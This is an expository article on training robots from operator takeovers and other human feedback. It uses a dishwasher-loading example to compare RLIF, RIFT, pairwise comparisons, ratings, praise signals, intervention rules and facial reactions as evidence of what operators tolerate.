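These rewards rank successful attempts mainly by speed, which may not be what the operator cares about. Suppose a clean placement takes 80 steps and a clumsy one takes 60, and both count as successes. Under the reward that Amin and colleagues use, the clean placement gets a penalty of 80 and the clumsy one a penalty of 60, so the robot learns the clumsy placement. Whoever defines success has to consider this effect, because the same reward would favor clean placements if the label covered the whole rack and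 leaning plates left no room for the last few dishes.

| Method | How it treats a silent step | What ranks behavior above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Reward of 0 | The risk of later takeovers |
| RIFT | Reward of 0 | That risk, then closeness to the prior policy |
| Q-OIL | No bonus | Task reward, with a preference for speed |
| HIL-SERL | Ordinary practice data | Success classifier, with a preference for speed |
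| $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ | Graded by a value function | Success labels and the number of steps |

### When the interventions stop

There is a simple argument that silence alone can't keep a policy improving. Suppose a robot learns only from interventions, and the operator no longer steps in. Under RLIF, every step then earns 0, the highest possible reward. No change to the policy can raise the total, so the reward doesn't favor clean placements over clumsy ones. Copying only the actions the operator let pass also stops helping, because this filter no longer removes anything.

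RIFT also cannot improve on a prior policy that never provokes an intervention. Both of its penalties are already as low as they can be, so the prior is the best policy under its objective.

The argument is only that once the interventions stop, any further improvement needs another source. The robot may already be far above the operator's threshold by then. There are three reasons to doubt that this limit on improvement is as strict as it sounds.

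**Staying clear of trouble.** A robot that moves imprecisely has a reason to do better than the operator requires. Suppose the operator catches any plate that tilts by more than 10 degrees, and the actual tilt varies around the robot's target with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. These are the resulting takeover rates:

| Target tilt | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| 9 degrees | 31% |
| 6 degrees | 2.3% |
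| 4 degrees | 0.1% |
| 0 degrees | Fewer than one in a million |

Learning to avoid takeovers will push the target down to about 4 degrees, well inside what the operator tolerates. But straightening the plate further, from 4 degrees to 0, prevents only about one takeover per 740 plates, so there is little incentive to continue. That incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more precise. With a standard deviation of half a degree, a target of 8 degrees already reduces takeovers to about 3 in 100,000 plates. Harm that appears later, such as a blocked slot, similarly improves the policy only while it keeps causing takeovers.

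The operator may become stricter as the robot improves. If the dishwasher operator raises their floor from 5 to 7, they start to interrupt clumsy placements, and RLIF again has interruptions to learn from. Data from before the change needn't prevent that learning. If the log holds 900 clumsy placements that the operator let pass and 100 later ones that they interrupted, the average immediate reward for a clumsy placement is −0.1, which is still worse than the 0 for a clean one.

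Pronovost and colleagues came close to testing the effect of a stricter standard. They had the simulated operator stop the lander even at descent speeds the expert normally used. RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. A demanding operator can thus push a policy beyond the behavior it started with.

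However, the robot then improves because the operator tolerates less, so its performance still depends on the operator's threshold. The evidence that people's standards rise is also limited, since each participant in Wang and colleagues' study saw only one robot. Training instructions can lower standards instead, as when Zhu and colleagues asked operators to allow more error as the policy improved. An engineer who wants standards to rise would probably have to ask operators to raise them.

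RIFT shows that a prior policy can rank behaviors the operator tolerates. How well this works depends on which behaviors the prior makes more likely. With the dishwasher robot's original policy as the prior and a very small $\omega$, RIFT removes the drops and keeps the other placements in their original proportions. This gives 29% clean placements and a mean value of 7.1, the same as copying the silent placements. If the prior instead made 50% clean placements, 20% clumsy ones and 30% drops, RIFT would reach 71% clean and a mean value of 8.9.

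RLIF, which uses no prior, favors neither clean nor clumsy placements, but its learning algorithm gives a small bonus for varied behavior. In the ideal case, it would therefore choose each half the time, for a mean value of 8.0. That is better than RIFT with the original prior, which favors clumsy placements, and worse than RIFT with the improved one.

To test this dependence, Pronovost and colleagues built a prior by training a policy from scratch on the intervention signal alone, so it contained no other information about landing. It succeeded in nearly half of attempts, and further training with RIFT made no meaningful difference. The theory had predicted this result, which makes it stronger evidence than another comparison in which RIFT does better.

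A good prior can therefore improve a policy beyond the operator's tolerance, but the improvement has to come from a source other than the operator's silence. That source is often demonstrations, so the demonstrator's skill again limits the policy. If the operator leaned the plates when showing the robot how to load the dishwasher, the prior will favor leaning plates, and RIFT will keep that behavior as long as nobody intervenes.

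## Asking the operator for more than silence

An operator who tolerates the crooked plate usually knows it is crooked and could say so in a few seconds. Engineers can ask operators to compare runs, rate them or follow a stated rule for stepping in, and they can also watch how operators react. These signals differ a lot in what engineers can learn from them about tolerated behavior and in how much work they add.

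### Comparing two runs the operator left alone

Suppose the engineer saves video of two placements that passed without a takeover, one clean and one clumsy, and asks the operator which was better. The original dishwasher operator, who values them at 10 and 6, picks the clean one, while the operator who thinks leaning plates drain better picks the clumsy one. The engineer can tell them apart from a single reliable answer, even though their intervention logs are identical.

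Real answers are less reliable. Researchers often use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the better option is more likely to win when the difference in value is larger:

$$\Pr(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)}}$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of the two options, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses. With $\beta=0.55$, the first operator picks the clean placement 90% of the time. An engineer who started with no idea which placement the operator preferred would be 90% sure after one answer and almost 99% sure after two that agree. If an operator stays silent on 98% of clean placements and 95% of clumsy ones, about 70 silences shift the odds as far as one such answer.

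People can prefer some robot runs to others even when all of them succeed. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared clips of successful runs on 11 tasks. Half of the clips came from a method that turns videos of human hands into robot motions, and half from ordinary remote control. Without knowing which was which, participants rated their preference from −100 to 100, with 0 for no preference. They preferred the video-based method in about 70% of comparisons. The published figures imply that about 13% were ties, which leaves about 17% for remote control.

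All of these clips would have received the same success label. But the researchers had asked participants to consider criteria such as stability and usefulness as training data, so the order partly reflects those instructions. The result is also a comparison between two collections of runs, which is easier than ranking two individual placements.

Some recent methods train on preferences drawn from operators' takeovers. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the robot's policy keeps predicting movements while the operator drives. If the operator doesn't hand back control, the method ranks the operator's movements above the predicted ones. *OHP-RL* (2026) also draws its preferences from the moment of intervention. These preferences rank a correction above something the operator rejected, so they don't directly rank two placements that the operator let pass.

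*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can leave less doubt about a person's reward than either demonstrations or corrections, because people can compare any two runs, including ones that start in different situations. The proof covers what comparisons can reveal in total, but ten answers supply only ten constraints.

### How many questions it takes

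If the robot has ten acceptable ways to place a plate, the operator could compare 45 pairs. An engineer who uses earlier answers to choose the next pair can rank all ten with at most 22 reliable answers, or find the favorite with 9. If each answer is right 90% of the time, asking three times and going with the majority raises that to 97%.

Real placements vary continuously, so an engineer can't list them all. Engineers usually describe each run by a few features instead, such as how far the plate tilts, how long the placement takes and how much room it leaves for the next plate. The robot then learns how much weight the operator gives each feature, so each answer also helps to rank runs that nobody has compared.

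Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed further. An engineer who is already 95% sure of an answer gains at most 0.29 bits of information from hearing it, while a question with two equally likely answers can provide up to 1 bit. The robot can therefore skip pairs that look nearly identical and pairs whose order follows from earlier answers.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with 12 people, who compared simulated motions of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The robot had first learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to a nearby person. Each participant answered 10 questions per task under four conditions. Starting the robot undecided about the neglected feature, so that its questions focused on it, significantly improved the reward the robot learned. Telling participants which feature to attend to also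 significantly improved it, and the two changes worked better together.

The researchers had told participants what the robot should prioritize, so the study shows that ten answers can recover a known set of priorities. People who have to work out their own priorities may answer less consistently. In simulations with a single neglected feature, focusing on that feature improved learning quickly but then made it worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others. If the dishwasher operator looks only at tilt, the robot can't learn how many extra seconds an upright plate is worth.

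*CRED* (2026) learned rewards from six questions per task in a user study on tabletop and navigation tasks, and ran them on physical robots. Learning from raw behavior usually takes far more questions. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each made 50 comparisons per task, giving 500 for pressing a button and 500 for opening a door, and they had to choose a winner every time. When someone considers two placements equally good, a forced choice adds noise, whereas a "no preference" option would record their indifference.

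Showing more runs at once can provide more information per question. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people ranked three motions of a robot arm handing them a marker, a cup or a spoon, which gives three pairwise orders per question. The researchers stopped at three to limit how much people had to remember. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let expert users explore groups of simulated behaviors, and the resulting policies earned 61% more reward than policies trained from pairs. The experts still found pairs easier to use.

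Comparisons among accepted runs can't replace data from takeovers. Merker and colleagues used simulated motions partly because a safety filter on a real robot would let through only acceptable behavior, and reward models trained on such data tend to overrate behavior that people reject. A robot trained only on clean and clumsy placements might badly misjudge a drop. The intervention log supplies examples of such failures, so the two kinds of data complement each other.

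### Ratings and praise

An operator who picks the clean placement over the clumsy one may approve of both or dislike both, so the engineer has to ask about one run at a time to find out where approval begins. If the operator lets a placement pass and then calls it "worse than it should be", they tolerated it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard such judgments are. Habibian and colleagues report that people struggle to score behavior consistently on an absolute scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because researchers assume they are easier. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), however, people who rated whole runs of simulated robots generally didn't find the task difficult, and policies trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

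Participants in that study often gave different ratings to runs with similar task scores. The paper treats these differences as preferences that the task score misses. That is plausible. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of the five volunteers sometimes preferred the lower-scoring of two runs because the other looked clumsy or indirect. But inconsistent raters would also give different ratings to such runs. Showing people some runs twice would help separate the two explanations.

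A praise button next to the takeover control requires less of the operator. The idea goes back to TAMER, an early system described in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). People trained TAMER by pressing buttons, a method modeled on clicker training for animals.

Suppose the dishwasher operator presses the praise button after 60% of clean placements and 5% of clumsy ones. A press then shifts the odds toward clean by a factor of 12. A placement that draws neither a press nor a takeover shifts the odds toward clumsy by a factor of about 2.4.

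If the operator gets bored and presses the button only a tenth as often, the engineer can learn as much as before from each press but almost nothing from silence. Operators' habits vary and can change during a session, so the engineer would have to keep estimating how often this operator praises good work. Having the operator rate a random sample of clips after the session avoids this problem, because every clip in the sample gets a rating.

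### Giving the operator a rule

The engineer can instead tell the operator when to intervene. The instruction "Step in whenever you would do it better" reduces the allowed gap to roughly zero. If the operator is skilled, interventions are then as informative as possible in Pronovost and colleagues' sense, because only the best behavior avoids them.

An instruction to take over "whenever you would do it differently" would make an operator who usually fills the rack from the left reject a good placement on the right. "Whenever you would do it better" avoids this but ties the standard to the operator's skill, so a clumsy operator would leave clumsy placements alone. "Whenever you can see that it should be better" would suit the clumsy operator, provided the robot learns from when the operator takes over and doesn't copy the corrections.

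The rule should also apply to whole placements, because an operator who judges single movements would still let the robot dither over the rack.

Under a strict rule, a skilled operator would take over on 80 plates in every 100 instead of 30, given the robot's original mix of placements. Very strict supervision also gives the robot fewer mistakes to learn from, as Spencer and colleagues found when they varied the threshold in EIL. The operator could instead apply the strict rule in one session out of five, which would bring the average to 40 takeovers per 100 plates.

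A few strict sessions may be enough. If the operator in strict mode behaves like the pickier operator described earlier, who stays silent on 90% of clean placements and 20% of clumsy ones, one silence shifts the odds toward clean by a factor of 4.5, and one takeover shifts them toward clumsy by a factor of 8. The log has to record which rule was in force, or it will show the same clumsy placement accepted one day and rejected the next for no apparent reason. Giving the robot fragile plates would also make the operator stricter, but unlike changing the instruction, it would change which placement is best.

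The evidence for strict rules comes mostly from simulated operators, whose thresholds researchers can set precisely. However, the person who supervised RLIF on a real arm used a similarly demanding standard with good results. Human operators may interpret a rule differently or drift away from it. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, conflicting instructions seem to have made the ratings worse. An engineer can check for drift by showing the operator a few clips of known quality at the start of each session and asking where they would have stepped in.

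### Smiles, frowns and other reactions

Operators also react without anyone asking. A sigh at a crooked plate would be useful evidence of tolerance and requires no extra effort from the operator, but it is hard to interpret.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and recorded 49 people. The robot made 43 errors, and people visibly reacted to all but one. These are some of their reactions:

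| Reaction | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because an error is brief and an interaction lasted over five minutes on average. Even so, a smile clearly doesn't mean approval. A grimace is much more specific, but people didn't grimace at about four fifths of errors. They also reacted to their friends, their phones and the novelty of the robot. The first reaction came almost 19 seconds after an error on average, though the delay varied very widely, and by then the dishwasher robot could be holding the next plate.

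Some participants treated correct robot behavior as an error, such as gripping a cup tightly or pulling hard on the capsule dispenser. This is encouraging for anyone looking for tolerated behavior, since a developer's list of errors would not include such behavior.

In conversation, people may hide their reactions almost completely. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had 40 people talk with a robot that explained recipes and made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported a mistake in 27% of exchanges. A model that analyzed their faces did no better than chance. Seventeen other people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and judged 56% correctly, though always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%. The button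 may have made participants less expressive, but it recorded complaints that their faces didn't show.

People also differ in how visibly they react. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), an early study of 11 people teaching a robot to dance, found that frowns and smiles were each more than twice as frequent when the robot made a mistake. Three participants hardly reacted even to mistakes they noticed. Another frowned, sighed and looked away, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

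Training a model on the individual may help. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, recorded the faces of 25 people watching videos of humans and robots, some of which showed failures. Their model recognized reactions to failure with 66% accuracy in people it hadn't seen before, and with 85% accuracy after training on 5% of the same person's data. Always guessing "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time. The 85% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the 5% at random, so the model may have trained on moments right next to those in the test.

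Reactions can also rank whole runs. Cui and colleagues recorded people watching a robot sort objects for recycling, and paid them according to how well the robot did. They trained a model on the same people's reactions to a simulated taxi game, then used it to rank eight sorting runs from all the viewers' pooled reactions. The ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the runs differed in whether the robot recycled a can, the wrong object or nothing, a much larger difference than between a straight plate and a crooked one. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals instead of faces, and for several people the robot eventually did about as well as it did with a detailed hand-written reward.

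A more promising use of reactions is to decide when to ask. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people assemble a bench and pack boxes with a robot arm. For half the participants, the robot paused when a facial expression or remark suggested an error and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" The others had to report errors themselves. In the assembly task, the robot that asked learned of errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the one that didn't, and participants were more satisfied with how it handled them (median 6.25 versus 5 out of 7).

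One participant had noticed an error but didn't plan to report it because they doubted that the robot could fix it. They reported it only after the robot asked a neutral question. Another participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. Doubt and discomfort are both reasons for silence that have nothing to do with approval.

### When the answer isn't worth the effort

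Extra questions can add little time, so they need not sacrifice much of the low effort that makes interventions attractive. If each clip lasts 10 seconds and answering takes 5, ten comparisons of two clips take about four minutes, while supervising 100 plates at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. The operator can also answer after the session, when a moment's inattention won't break a plate.

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of their questions with that of physically guiding a robot arm, using a separate group of 12 people. The questions were much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on the workload survey). Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that could be due to chance, and most of it disappeared when they left out physical demand. Comparing runs may therefore take just as much thought as guiding the arm, even though it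 takes less physical effort.

The effort is hardest to justify when the options are nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the same $\beta$, these are the answers an engineer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the operator's preference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Difference in value | Better placement chosen | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | about 10 |
| 1 | 63% | about 110 |
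| 0.2 | 53% | about 2,600 |

In the last row, 18 hours of questions gain 0.2 per plate. A robot that picks between the two placements at random loses 0.1 per plate on average, so the engineer should let it do that instead of asking.

If an operator answers "no preference" several times in a row about the same kind of difference, the engineer has a good reason to stop asking, but should first put the question once to whoever unloads the dishwasher.
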